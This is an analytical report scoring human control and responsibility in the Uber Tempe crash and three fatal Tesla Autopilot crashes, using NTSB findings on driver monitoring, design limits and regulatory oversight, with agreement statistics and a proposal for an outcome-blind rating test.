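The television show started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the vehicle reached a public road. The operator's attention had not had time to wear out, so research on how monitoring declines over a single session doesn't explain her choice. Complacency that grew over many earlier trips might explain it, as Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, argues in a statement attached to the report, citing her 73 previous runs on the route. This is plausible, but nobody had reviewed her earlier recordings. If they had shown her using a phone from her first week alone in the vehicle, habit or indifference would be a better explanation than complacency.

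The Board also described her longest look away as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". A deliberate choice can still be complacent, since someone may choose to watch a show because the vehicle has always driven without trouble. But for tracing, deliberate choice and complacency affect different scores. Her understanding was poor if she was unable to monitor well and did not know it. If she knew the risk and started the show anyway, her understanding may have been good, and she failed in her responsibility instead. Like the drunk driver, she made the relevant choice before setting off. How much blame she deserves is a separate question, which went to court after prosecutors charged her but not Uber.

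What Uber's managers should have expected is a separate question from her choice. They employed 254 operators in Tempe and knew of 18 at the company who had broken the phone rule. The number may have been higher, because managers mostly looked for offenders after a report. Uber could have used its camera footage to compare operators who kept their phones away with those who did not. The incapacity argument would be stronger if the operators who kept their phones away also missed hazards, and weaker if they watched the road well for hours.

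### The pedestrian and the road

The scores leave out the pedestrian's own conduct. She crossed in front of an approaching vehicle at night, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, although Arizona law required her to use a crosswalk there. The NTSB considered the level of methamphetamine in her blood a strong indication of impairment and concluded that drugs had possibly affected her perception and judgement. Landsberg wrote that everyone bears some responsibility for their own safety.

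None of this lowers the tracking score, because a person in the road is a reason to brake whether or not she is allowed to be there. It does not affect the tracing score either, so the scores alone would give an incomplete account of the crash.

The road also gets no score. Brick paving on the central reservation looked like a path and led towards the place where the victim crossed, alongside signs directing pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. An assessor could add a road designer to the tracing table, but the NTSB provides almost no evidence of what that person understood about automated vehicles.

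### Recommendations and NHTSA's reply

The Board recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and that it evaluate these assessments, including the plans for keeping operators attentive. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattention, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. By then, Uber had gone back to two people per vehicle, installed cameras that detected inattention in real time, and limited its tests to 25 mph.

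Several of these measures would also affect tracing. An official who had read and questioned Uber's plan would have had a much better chance of understanding the system than anyone in Arizona had in March 2018. The official would still have had to accept some responsibility for approving it, and a permit process can become paperwork that nobody feels responsible for.

The NTSB (2019) issued the recommendations on 11 December and asked for replies within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) answered on 6 March that it shared the concern about testing on public roads but would keep the reports voluntary. It said developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that requiring reports would not be appropriate "at this time". It promised to reconsider the recommendations once there was more agreement. The NTSB had already acknowledged how hard it was to measure an automated system's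 perception, but thought this made a review of the whole safety plan more necessary. When its report came out, 16 companies had submitted a voluntary assessment to NHTSA, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator on board.

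## The fatal Tesla Autopilot crashes

Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, the three drivers who died while using Autopilot were in their own cars, and nobody supervised them. The evidence about them comes mainly from vehicle logs, phone records and relatives' accounts, and Tesla supplied much of it. After the Williston crash, the NTSB relied on Tesla's software to retrieve and interpret the car's log because no commercial tool could read it.

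In Autopilot, adaptive cruise control manages the car's speed and Autosteer keeps it in its lane. All three cars also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which are separate from Autopilot. While Autosteer is on, a sensor measures torque (turning force) on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver is paying attention. If it detects none for long enough, the car shows a message, then sounds chimes and eventually slows to a stop.

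### Williston, 7 May 2016

The Model S was heading east in clear daylight on US-27A, a divided highway with side roads and driveways. The speed limit was 65 mph.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.4 minutes | The car slows almost to a stop and the driver takes manual control |
| 6.2 minutes | The driver switches Autosteer back on |
| 1 minute 51 seconds | He raises the set speed to 74 mph |
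| 1 minute 35 seconds | From here on, cruise control detects no vehicle ahead |
| Up to 10.4 seconds | The car and the truck come within sight of each other |
| 0 | The car hits the semitrailer at 74 mph |

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him a warning seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but never sounded the second, louder one. He could restart the sequence just by touching the wheel. The longest hands-off stretch between alerts lasted nearly six minutes.

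The log contains no sign that the car detected the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. The car gave no collision warning, and neither the car nor the driver braked. The 40-year-old driver had no alcohol or drugs in his blood, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Phone records show no calls or texts near the time of the crash, but his phone and one of his laptops were too badly damaged for investigators to rule out other uses.

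The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield as the probable cause, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance by letting the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

### Mountain View, 23 March 2018

The driver of the Model X was on his way to work on US-101, where the speed limit was 65 mph. An exit lane split off to the left of his lane. A gore, a triangle of paved road that vehicles are not supposed to enter, separated the two lanes. It had a concrete barrier and a crash attenuator at its far end.

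| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 minutes 55 seconds | Autopilot comes on for the last time |
| 10 to 6 seconds | The car follows another at 64 to 66 mph, about 83 feet behind |
| 5.9 seconds | Autosteer steers left towards the gore, with no hands detected from about this point |
| 3.9 seconds | The car is inside the gore and begins to accelerate from 61.9 mph |
| 0 | The car hits the attenuator at 70.8 mph |

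After the Tesla left its lane, it no longer detected the vehicle in front, which had stayed in that lane, so cruise control accelerated the car towards the driver's set speed of 75 mph. The collision systems did not detect the attenuator, so there was no warning or emergency braking.

During the last stretch on Autopilot, the driver got two visual warnings for hands-off driving, one of which led to a chime. None came in the last six seconds before the crash. He was a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple. Tests found no alcohol or other drugs in his system. A game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use over the last 11.5 minutes was consistent with playing it. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone.

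He also knew this spot was dangerous. Four days earlier, he had texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The log shows the car steering left that day and again on 27 February, apparently near the same gore area. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Autopilot "steering the sport utility vehicle into a highway gore area due to system limitations", together with the driver's lack of response. It attributed his lack of response to distraction, likely from the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. The car's ineffective monitoring of his engagement contributed to the crash, and the damaged attenuator contributed to the severity of his injuries.

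### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

The Model 3 was heading south on US 441 shortly before dawn, at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. A truck leaving a farm driveway slowed at a stop sign but did not fully stop.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.3 seconds | The driver turns on cruise control at 69 mph |
| 9.9 seconds | He turns on Autosteer |
| 7.7 seconds | From here on, the system detects no hands on the wheel |
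| About 4 seconds | Another car passes in front of the truck, which then starts to cross |
| 0 | The Tesla hits the semitrailer at 69 mph |

The driver got no hands-off warning because, at that speed, the first one would have come only after about 25 seconds with hands off the wheel. Emergency braking required the camera and radar data to agree. According to Tesla, the camera system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and its data never matched the radar's.

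The driver was 50, healthy and sober, and was not texting or talking on the phone. He took this road to work every day. His wife said that he had researched Teslas for years before buying one, and that he was vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car.

The NTSB again attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on automation". The contributing factors were an Autopilot design that let the driver disengage from driving, Tesla's failure to limit where people could use it, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

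### Scores for the three crashes

The scores below are again this report's own illustration. As in the Tempe table, C stands for understanding and D for responsibility, and each role is scored for the best-placed person in it.

| | Williston | Mountain View | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking: do not hit what is ahead | 0–1 | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Tracking: stay in the lane | 4–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Tracking: hold the speed the driver set | 5 | 4–5 | 5 |
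| Tracking: keep to the speed limit | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Tracking: keep the driver attentive | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| Tracking: operate only in suitable conditions | 0–1 | 2–3 | 0–1 |
| Tracing: driver | C 0–3, D 1–2 | C 3–4, D 1–2 | C 0–4, D 1–3 |
| Tracing: Tesla designer | C 3–4, D 1–3 | C 3–4, D 1–3 | C 4–5, D 1–3 |
| Tracing: Tesla manager | C 2–4, D 1–3 | C 3–4, D 1–3 | C 4–5, D 1–3 |
| Tracing: NHTSA official | C 1–3, D 0–2 | C 2–3, D 1–2 | C 3–4, D 1–2 |
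| Tracking result | 0–1 | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Tracing result | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |

The tracking result is the score for the first reason, which had the most weight in each encounter. For tracing, operational control and human involvement both score 5. The original cascade and the stricter rule give the same ranges.

As in Tempe, the two rules could still give different results within those ranges. This would happen if the driver in Delray Beach accepted responsibility but believed the car would brake for a truck, while everyone at Tesla understood it wouldn't but felt this was the driver's concern.

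### A wrong turn and two missed trucks

In the two Florida crashes, Autopilot held its lane and speed after the truck appeared, as it would have on an empty road. In Mountain View, it created the danger by steering out of a safe lane and then speeding up.

In Mountain View, the software alone would deserve a tracking score of 0, but the system includes the driver, who had corrected a similar error at least twice. The car and driver together had therefore responded to the barrier before, and this kind of evidence from similar situations supports a middle score. The Williston record has no comparable intervention. In Delray Beach, the only such evidence is how the driver's wife described him, so the range is wider.

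The difference also affects what a driver has to do. In Williston, the driver had to notice a crossing truck that the car had missed, and he had several seconds to do it. The NTSB calculated up to 10.4 seconds from when the two vehicles came into view, although a witness saw the car come over the crest before the truck began its turn. In Mountain View, the driver had six seconds to notice that the car itself was doing something wrong. A driver who believes that the worst Autopilot can do is miss something might think a brief look away is safe on a clear road, but the Mountain View driver had reason to know otherwise.

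### Whether the cars worked as designed

After the Williston crash, NHTSA found no defect, and the NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing truck. Tesla told the NTSB that the collision systems in the Delray Beach car were also not designed to identify a crossing truck, and were not meant to prevent crashes at high speeds. One could argue that both cars did what their designers wanted, and so tracked the designers' reasons even if they failed to track everyone else's.

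This argument is mistaken because the designers' specification is not the same as their reasons for it. Tesla's engineers did not want the car to hit trucks. Emergency braking could not yet handle crossing traffic, so they relied on the assumptions that the driver would be attentive and the road would have no cross-traffic, which made this limitation tolerable.

The procedure for scoring tracking can test whether the cars responded when either assumption failed, that the driver was watching the road or that the road had no side streets. If the driver in Williston stopped watching the road, the car would continue for minutes before responding, and it would behave the same on a road with side streets as on a motorway. It tracked the designers' reasons for holding a lane and a speed, but hardly tracked the assumptions that were supposed to make this safe.

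The designers' reasons also conflicted with each other. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads", where vehicles enter and leave only by ramps. Yet the software classed US-27A as a "preferred roadway", apparently because it had a central divider, and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. The other road the driver used that day had no divider, and there the software capped his speed at 5 mph over the limit. Tesla had therefore already made the car's behaviour depend on road type, but the software used a different test from the one in the manual.

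It is hard to say that the car in the Mountain View crash worked as designed, since Autosteer is meant to keep the car in its lane. Investigators never found exactly why it failed to do so. The line on the right side of the gore was faded, and Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost track of its lane for a moment, picked up the stronger line on the left, or both. Tesla had told drivers not to use Autosteer where lane markings were faded or ambiguous, so the failure was foreseeable, but it still wasn't what the designers wanted the car to do.

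### What the warnings show

Tesla's warnings are good evidence that someone at the company understood the system's limits. The ten pages on driver assistance in the Williston car's manual contain 16 warnings and four cautions. The Mountain View car's manual has more than 50 warnings about Autopilot. These warnings support a score of at least 3 for a designer's understanding of the technology.

The warnings are weaker evidence that the designers understood the people who would use Autopilot. They evidently expected some drivers to stop paying attention, since they built the steering-wheel alerts. But at the time of the Williston crash, a driver going faster than 45 mph could take his hands off the wheel for one to five minutes before the first alert. Either the designers underestimated how quickly attention drifts, or they knew and accepted the risk. An assessor would need internal records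 to tell which, and the two explanations affect different scores.

The manual is very weak evidence of what the drivers understood. In a statement attached to the NTSB report on Williston, Board member Christopher Hart wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget or ignore it. He also found the warning about roads ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway, and thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to conclude that they needn't pay attention. The Williston driver's understanding is therefore rated 0–3. The upper end for the Delray Beach driver is 4, because by then the published conditions included roads with no cross-traffic.

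On-screen messages are harder to miss. Before first using Autosteer, the Mountain View driver had to acknowledge a notice that it was in "Beta" (still under development) and that he should keep his hands on the wheel. A shorter reminder appeared each time he switched Autopilot on. His wife also remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. But this shows only that he received the instruction. The text to his friend is much better evidence of understanding, because in it he described in his own words the failure that later killed him.

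Tesla's changes to the car are better evidence of how responsible people there felt than the warnings are, since an engineer who felt deeply responsible for drivers' safety would probably write much the same warnings.

### What Tesla learned from Williston

The NTSB adopted its Williston report on 12 September 2017, six months before the Mountain View crash and almost 18 months before Delray Beach. The agency asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to limit their systems to the conditions they had designed them for, and to find a better way to sense whether a driver was engaged. Tesla was a party to the investigation, so some of its staff presumably knew much of the evidence earlier.

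From then on, Tesla's managers had written notice that a driver had kept his hands off the wheel for nearly all of a long trip, that touching the wheel did not prove a driver was watching the road, and that people used Autopilot on roads where it could not handle crossing traffic. All three points applied to the Delray Beach crash, in which a Tesla again drove under a semitrailer on a Florida highway with side roads. A designer or manager should score 4–5 for understanding in that case.

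The case is weaker for Mountain View. The Williston report warned Tesla about inattentive drivers, but not about a car steering itself towards a barrier. The managers' lower score rises from 2 to 3, and the designers' range stays the same. The car's log contained both of the driver's earlier corrections, but this would raise someone's score only if they had examined the log before the crash. Staff at a Tesla service centre checked the car that month for a navigation fault that stopped the cruise control from working, but they could not reproduce the fault.

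The extra knowledge does not raise the tracing result for either crash, because responsibility was already the lower score. But it does make a low responsibility score easier to defend, since a manager who knows exactly what can go wrong has less excuse for failing to address it.

In September 2016, before the NTSB report, Tesla shortened the time before the first alert and began to disable Autosteer after three alerts. After the Mountain View crash, it made the alerts more immediate. By the time of the Delray Beach crash, a driver at 69 mph would get the first alert after about 25 seconds, compared with three minutes for the driver in Mountain View. But Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to roads without cross-traffic, the change that would have mattered most in Delray Beach.

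The other five manufacturers told the NTSB what they were doing about driver monitoring. According to the NTSB, Tesla had not officially replied to either recommendation as of January 2020, though it had supplied a diagram of its new alert timings. The lack of an official reply reflects badly on the company, but it is weak evidence about individuals. An engineer may have argued for limiting the roads where Autopilot could be used and been overruled, in which case her responsibility score could be higher than the one in the table.

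### Overreliance

The NTSB found overreliance on automation in all three crashes, but the evidence for it varies a great deal and is strongest for Williston. The driver in that crash kept his hands off the wheel for almost all of 37 minutes and touched it mainly when the car warned him, so he was clearly trusting the car to steer. Even in this case, the NTSB stated in its findings that it could not determine why he was inattentive, although it attributed his inattention to overreliance in its statement of probable cause.

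The Board also found that the Williston driver lacked an understanding of the system's limits, reasoning that he "either did not know of or did not heed" the manual. Not knowing of the manual would lower his score for understanding, while not heeding it would lower his score for responsibility, as with the safety driver in Tempe. His eight speeding violations in about five years are consistent with a willingness to take risks, but many people who speed would not knowingly let a car drive them into a truck.

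"Overreliance" seems an odd description of the Mountain View driver, who had complained about the car's behaviour at the same spot. Perhaps he trusted Autopilot in general and forgot where he was, or thought he would feel the car turn in time to correct it, as he had before. Trust matters less in the scores, where his understanding is the best supported of the three drivers' and his score for responsibility is low. The NTSB partly agrees, since it ruled out unfamiliarity with the vehicle as a factor and put distraction before overreliance.

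The evidence is weakest for Delray Beach. Autopilot had been on for less than ten seconds, so the driver had no time to grow bored while using it. The NTSB inferred overreliance from 7.7 seconds without steering torque and from his failure to react. But the truck began to cross only about four seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 400 feet away, and one second of inattention would have used up a quarter of that distance. He may well have relaxed because Autopilot was on, which would fit with his turning it on and letting go of the wheel. But drivers without automation also look away for a few seconds, and we can't determine from the records whether he would have done so without Autopilot.

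### Steering-wheel sensing

After Williston, the NTSB concluded that torque on the wheel is a poor measure of attention, because driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Judged by torque alone, the Mountain View driver would have seemed fairly careful. In the log, the sensor registered his hands for about two-thirds of the time Autopilot was on, but he was probably playing a game for part of that time.

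The sensor can also miss hands that are on the wheel. According to the NTSB, resting hands may produce no torque that the system can detect. The Board had stated in its earlier Williston report that the weight of a driver's hands was enough. Both statements could be true because the two cars were different models, but an assessor needs to know how sensitive the sensor was before reading "no torque" as "no hands".

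This is a problem for the Board's reasoning about Delray Beach. If steering wheel torque is a poor measure of whether a driver is watching the road, then 7.7 seconds without torque is weak evidence that the driver had stopped watching. The stronger evidence is that he did not brake or steer.

Shorter warning delays would not have solved the problem. The Williston report mentions a European rule, then about to take effect, that required a visual warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving. Such warnings would have interrupted the Williston driver many times. But the last hands-off period was about six seconds in Mountain View and 7.7 seconds in Delray Beach, so a 15-second limit would have produced no warning in either. An alert fast enough for those crashes would also go off whenever an attentive driver briefly relaxed his grip.

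A camera that follows the driver's head or eyes measures something closer to attention. The NTSB noted in 2017 that the 2018 Cadillac CT6 had a camera that tracked the driver's head position, so Tesla's managers could have known of an alternative before both later crashes. Such a camera might have detected a driver who held the wheel while looking at his phone, but whether it would have prevented the crashes depends on how quickly the system reacted.

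The steering-wheel alerts are evidence for the tracking score because they show how far the car responded to the need for an attentive driver. In the first two crashes, the alerts responded, after a delay, to whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, which supports a score of 1–2. In Delray Beach, the car behaved exactly as it would have with a fully attentive driver, so the score is 0–1.

### Limits on where Autopilot could be used

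Using Autopilot on US 441 was more clearly outside its operational design domain than using it on US-27A. In the five miles around the crash, 34 roads and private driveways joined the highway. But Autopilot worked on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB pointed out that partially automated cars could already identify the type of road they were on, and concluded that Tesla should have used this to limit where Autopilot could be used.

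Tesla disagreed, telling the NTSB during the Mountain View investigation that such limits did not apply to partial automation "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

The definition of partial automation gives Tesla's position some support, because it requires the driver to watch the road at all times. An attentive driver could probably have used Autopilot safely on US-27A. But the argument assumes that drivers stay attentive, and the Williston investigation had shown how badly that assumption could fail. The NTSB reasoned that manufacturers have more reason to restrict partial automation than higher levels because it has more limits. This seems right for crossing traffic, which Tesla knew the car could not handle without the driver.

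Tesla's statement could also support a low score for responsibility, since it leaves the choice of road entirely to the driver. However, the company made the statement during an investigation that ran until 2020, possibly after the Delray Beach crash, so it is safer as evidence of Tesla's general position than of what anyone there believed on 1 March 2019.

Restricting Autopilot to certain roads would have improved tracking, even without improving the car's ability to detect trucks. If Autopilot had not switched on, both Florida drivers would have had to steer for themselves and would probably have been watching the road.

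It would have done much less in Mountain View, where the Tesla was on a large divided highway with exit ramps. The problem there was a faded lane line. This is harder for software to check than the type of road, because the fault that makes it misread the line may also keep it from detecting the error. In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for a driver whose hands were off the wheel when the car detected unusual lane lines. The NTSB could not say whether the alert would have prevented the crash.

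### Federal oversight

Some officials at NHTSA probably knew about the crossing-traffic problem before the Williston crash. From 2007, the agency developed tests for automatic braking but could not validate them for vehicles crossing each other's paths. Its track tests after Williston confirmed the problem. NHTSA (2018) answered the NTSB's Williston recommendations on 7 February, six weeks before the Mountain View crash. By 2019, an official working on the type of crash that happened at Delray Beach could therefore score up to 4 for understanding.

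Responsibility scores lower. The NTSB had asked NHTSA for a method of verifying that manufacturers limited their systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans" to develop one, and would use its authority if it found a trend of safety defects or systems that did not perform as designed. NHTSA thus accepted a general duty to act but put off acting until something had gone wrong. Its approach also does not cover crashes like the one in Williston, where a man died although NHTSA found no defect.

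The NTSB called this approach "misguided" and criticised NHTSA for not thoroughly investigating how people misused Autopilot. It asked the agency to evaluate whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk, and to work with SAE International on driver monitoring standards that would then become mandatory. The NTSB's criticism grew from one report to the next. It did not mention NHTSA in the probable cause for Williston or Mountain View, but it cited the agency's inaction as a contributing factor in Delray Beach.

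The scores change much less. An official's responsibility rises from 0–2 in Williston to 1–2 in the later crashes, because the agency had at least considered the problem and stated a policy. The NTSB could see whether an organisation had done what the NTSB asked, and found that it hadn't, but an agency's letter is weak evidence of what any one official felt responsible for.

Similar problems have since appeared in other cars. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in partial automation mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds in separate fatal crashes, both of which the NTSB investigated. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists alcohol-impaired driving, the limits of driver monitoring, and a lack of guidelines for partial automation as issues. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes steering-wheel sensing as inadequate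 and notes the lack of performance standards for driver monitoring. The attitudes of a few people at Tesla are less likely to explain a weakness that recurs at another carmaker.

### The truck drivers and the damaged barrier

In both Florida crashes, the NTSB named the truck driver first in its probable cause, but neither truck driver receives a score. The truck driver in Williston had about as much time to see the car as the car's driver had to see the truck, and police cited the truck driver for failing to yield. His blood contained traces of marijuana, but the NTSB could not determine whether he was impaired. The truck driver in Delray Beach told investigators that one of the approaching vehicles had flickered its lights, which he took as a signal to go. The Tesla's log showed no change in the car's headlights for at least 45 seconds before the crash.

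Like the pedestrian in Tempe, neither truck driver belongs on the tracing list, so the scores alone do not show that both crashes would probably have been avoided if the trucks had waited a few seconds. Better tracking would also not have made the truck drivers' choices safer for other motorists.

The assessment of the Mountain View crash leaves out the damaged attenuator that the Tesla hit. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been repaired in time. A Toyota had hit it at more than 75 mph 11 days earlier, when it was still working, and the Toyota's driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage, and the state's transport department, Caltrans, did not find it until 20 March. Caltrans had not scheduled a replacement when the Tesla crashed three days later.

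The attenuator falls outside the system boundary because it did not affect how the car steered or how the driver supervised it, while the faded lane line falls inside because it may have misled Autosteer. Caltrans was responsible for both. An assessor could therefore add a Caltrans official to the table for failing to repaint the line, but leave out the failure to maintain the attenuator, which probably led to the driver's death.

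Vehicles had struck the attenuator at least five times in the three years before the Tesla crash, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit attenuator in its district. Human drivers evidently found this junction difficult too. That doesn't excuse the software, but any assessment of how badly Autosteer performed there should compare it with human drivers on the same stretch of road.

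## Whether the scores agree with the investigators

The table below compares the scores with the NTSB's reports on four crashes under three headings (driver, company policy and automation design), making 12 comparisons. The driver's score is the lower of understanding and responsibility. The company policy score is the lower of the same two scores for the best-placed manager, and the automation design score is the tracking result. Each score is followed by the most prominent place the NTSB gave the matter in its report. Both the scores and the sorting are original analysis, and another reader might sort some items differently.

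| | Driver | Company policy | Automation design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 1–2; probable cause | 2–3; contributing factor | 1–2; criticised, but not named as a cause |
| Williston | 0–2; probable cause | 1–3; no separate judgement | 0–1; contributing factor |
| Mountain View | 1–2; probable cause | 1–3; criticised, but not named as a cause | 1–2; probable cause |
| Delray Beach | 0–3; probable cause | 1–3; contributing factor | 0–2; contributing factor |

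No score reaches 4, where the high band starts, so if each cell is judged only as deficient or not, all 12 are deficient. The NTSB identified a shortcoming in 11 of them, so its findings agree with the scores in all but one cell.

The exception is company policy in Williston, and it may depend only on how the NTSB's criticism is classified. The NTSB criticised Autopilot's design partly for letting the driver use it in ways Tesla had warned against. This is arguably a criticism of company policy, since Tesla decided where Autopilot would switch on. Counting it as one raises the agreement to 12 out of 12.

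The count doesn't show some more interesting disagreements. Some are about the importance of each cause, which only the NTSB ranks. Tempe and Mountain View have the same tracking score, but the NTSB named the automation's failure in its statement of probable cause only for Mountain View. Others are about how to explain a crash, such as whether the Mountain View driver relied too much on Autopilot or understood the danger and did too little about it.

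The scores and the Board's findings also cover different things under company policy. Across the three Tesla crashes, the Board went from making no separate judgement of Tesla's policy to calling it a contributing factor. The best-placed manager stays at 1–3 throughout because the scores concern individuals. The Board also included the pedestrian and the two truck drivers among the causes, but they have no scores.

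### Agreement by default

The scores agree with the investigators in 11 out of 12 cells, or 92 per cent, but an assessor could have reached the same figure by writing "deficient" in every cell without opening the records.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each side uses each verdict. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the table above:

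```
observed agreement = 11/12
chance agreement   = (12/12 × 11/12) + (0/12 × 1/12) = 11/12

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)
      = (11/12 − 11/12) / (1/12)
      = 0
```

Chance agreement is the probability that both sides choose "deficient" plus the probability that neither does. If the reader refiles the Williston cell, both sides choose "deficient" every time. Chance agreement is then 1, and kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

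The result changes if a score of 3 counts as adequate and the assessor takes the highest score in every range. The four company cells and the Delray Beach driver then pass, leaving seven deficient cells. Agreement with the NTSB falls to 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent, but kappa rises to 0.23. The rise depends entirely on the Williston company cell, where the assessor now agrees with the NTSB that nothing was deficient. Reclassifying that cell brings kappa back to 0.

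The underlying problem is that the four cases are too similar. In each, a vehicle failed to brake in time for something ahead and somebody died. Calvert and colleagues inferred a failure of tracking largely from the absence of suitable braking, and by that rule every crash of this kind fails. The scores here also take similar situations into account, so they vary slightly, from 0–1 in Williston to 1–2 in Tempe and Mountain View. But no case comes close to passing, so we cannot tell whether the method would give a passing score to a vehicle that was under meaningful human control.

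The NTSB also draws little contrast between the parties to a fatal crash. Its investigators look for things that somebody could change, so they will probably find something to criticise about most parties.

The 12 cells also provide less evidence than 12 independent tests would. Three of the crashes involve versions of the same carmaker's system. Tracking covers the car and driver together, so a driver's inattention can lower the scores in two columns.

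### Shared records

The scores depend on facts that the NTSB collected, so they are not independent of its findings, even if an assessor ignores the Board's conclusions. Misleading records would bias the scores and the findings in the same direction. For example, the Board's view of the Delray Beach driver relies partly on a steering-wheel sensor that can miss a resting hand, and his scores rely on the same sensor.

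The 2020 assessment by Calvert and colleagues is a partial exception. Its evidence for Tempe was the preliminary report, which gave no probable cause, so the researchers could not have copied one from it. The facts still came from the NTSB, but the judgements were their own. The table compares these judgements with the NTSB's final report:

| 2020 judgement on Tempe | Final report |
|---|---|
| The operator was inattentive | Agrees, and makes this the probable cause |
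| People who only monitor cannot be expected to do it well | Agrees in part: complacency is typical, but an attentive operator would probably have had time to act |
| It is doubtful that the operator could appreciate the system's capabilities | Rules out her knowledge of the system as a factor |
| Disabled emergency braking was a probable cause | Agrees in part: the braking design increased the risk, but is not in the statement of probable cause |
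| The software detected the pedestrian but ignored her as an anomaly | Disagrees: the software tracked her until impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path |
| The designers understood the whole system, including its human driver | Disagrees in part: Uber did not adequately recognise the risk of complacency |
| The designers had a limited sense of their own responsibility | Gives no direct answer, though it finds an inadequate safety culture |

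Only the first judgement is a clear success, and it was hardly a prediction, because the preliminary report had already described the operator's repeated glances down. The second judgement matters more, because Calvert and colleagues based their whole argument about drivers on it. The final report supports their general claim about monitoring but doesn't support inferring this operator's incapacity from it.

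The third row is less of a contradiction than it looks, because an operator can know how a system works and still overestimate her ability to supervise it. The Board ruled out ignorance of how the system worked, while Calvert and colleagues were at least as concerned about overconfidence in supervising it. In the fifth row, they were wrong about the details, which do not appear in the preliminary report they cited. But they did attribute part of the failure to the software's perception, and so did the final report, though the preliminary report had given little reason to expect that finding.

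The 2020 assessment's omission of Uber's management is more telling, since three of the five contributing factors in the final report concern management. The preliminary report contained few facts about it, but the theory should at least have prompted Calvert and colleagues to ask who ran the test programme.

For the Williston crash, "Retrospective analysis of meaningful human control in fatal automated driving crashes" used evidence from NHTSA rather than the NTSB. It listed the sensors' failure to detect the trailer as the probable cause and recorded the driver's state as unknown, whereas the NTSB's probable cause concerned the two drivers. Agreement was lower where the evidence was more independent, but one crash is far too little to establish a pattern.

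### Judging a crash after the fact

Both the NTSB and anyone scoring these crashes know how they ended, which can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time.

Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney tested outcome bias in a 1991 study of medical accidents. They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions between two sets, and 112 practising anaesthetists rated the care without knowing the purpose of the study.

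Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

In a 1995 experiment on hindsight, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of participants whether a city should take a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent thought it should. Another group saw much the same evidence, but learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. In that group, 57 per cent found the city negligent. A third group also knew about the flood but received instructions meant to counteract hindsight. Their judgements did not differ significantly from those of the second group.

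Neither experiment involved automated cars or trained crash investigators, so the size of the effect could differ here. Some influence of the outcome is also reasonable, because a car hitting a truck is evidence of how well the car detects trucks. But the severity of an injury often depends on luck and is little evidence of what a manager understood the month before.

Scores for tracing seem more vulnerable to hindsight than many of the NTSB's findings. The Board uses speeds and distances to calculate how long a driver had to see a truck, and who died doesn't affect the result. A high score for understanding requires that a person knew "this kind of failure could happen", but after a crash an assessor can easily read a vague warning in an old document as knowledge of exactly that failure.

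Hindsight could also increase agreement. If knowing about the death makes both the Board and the assessor harsher on the company, their verdicts will match more often without either being more accurate. The flood experiment suggests that telling assessors to beware of hindsight is not enough, so a proper test would have to hide the outcome from them.

### A sounder test

A better test would have one group prepare the evidence and another score it. The first group would take the factual reports and their attachments from the NTSB's public dockets and remove every finding, recommendation and statement of cause, along with names, places and dates. A well-known system such as Autopilot would be hard to disguise, so each rater should say after scoring whether they recognised the case.

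To hide the outcome from raters, the organisers would end each file when the hazard first came into view, or at a randomly chosen moment if the drive was uneventful. Raters could still score tracing as usual, because the evidence for it dates from before the encounter. To score tracking, they would have to predict from design records, track tests and earlier drives whether the car and driver would respond in time. The organisers could then test the score by comparing the prediction with what happened, which they can hardly do when raters already know about the collision.

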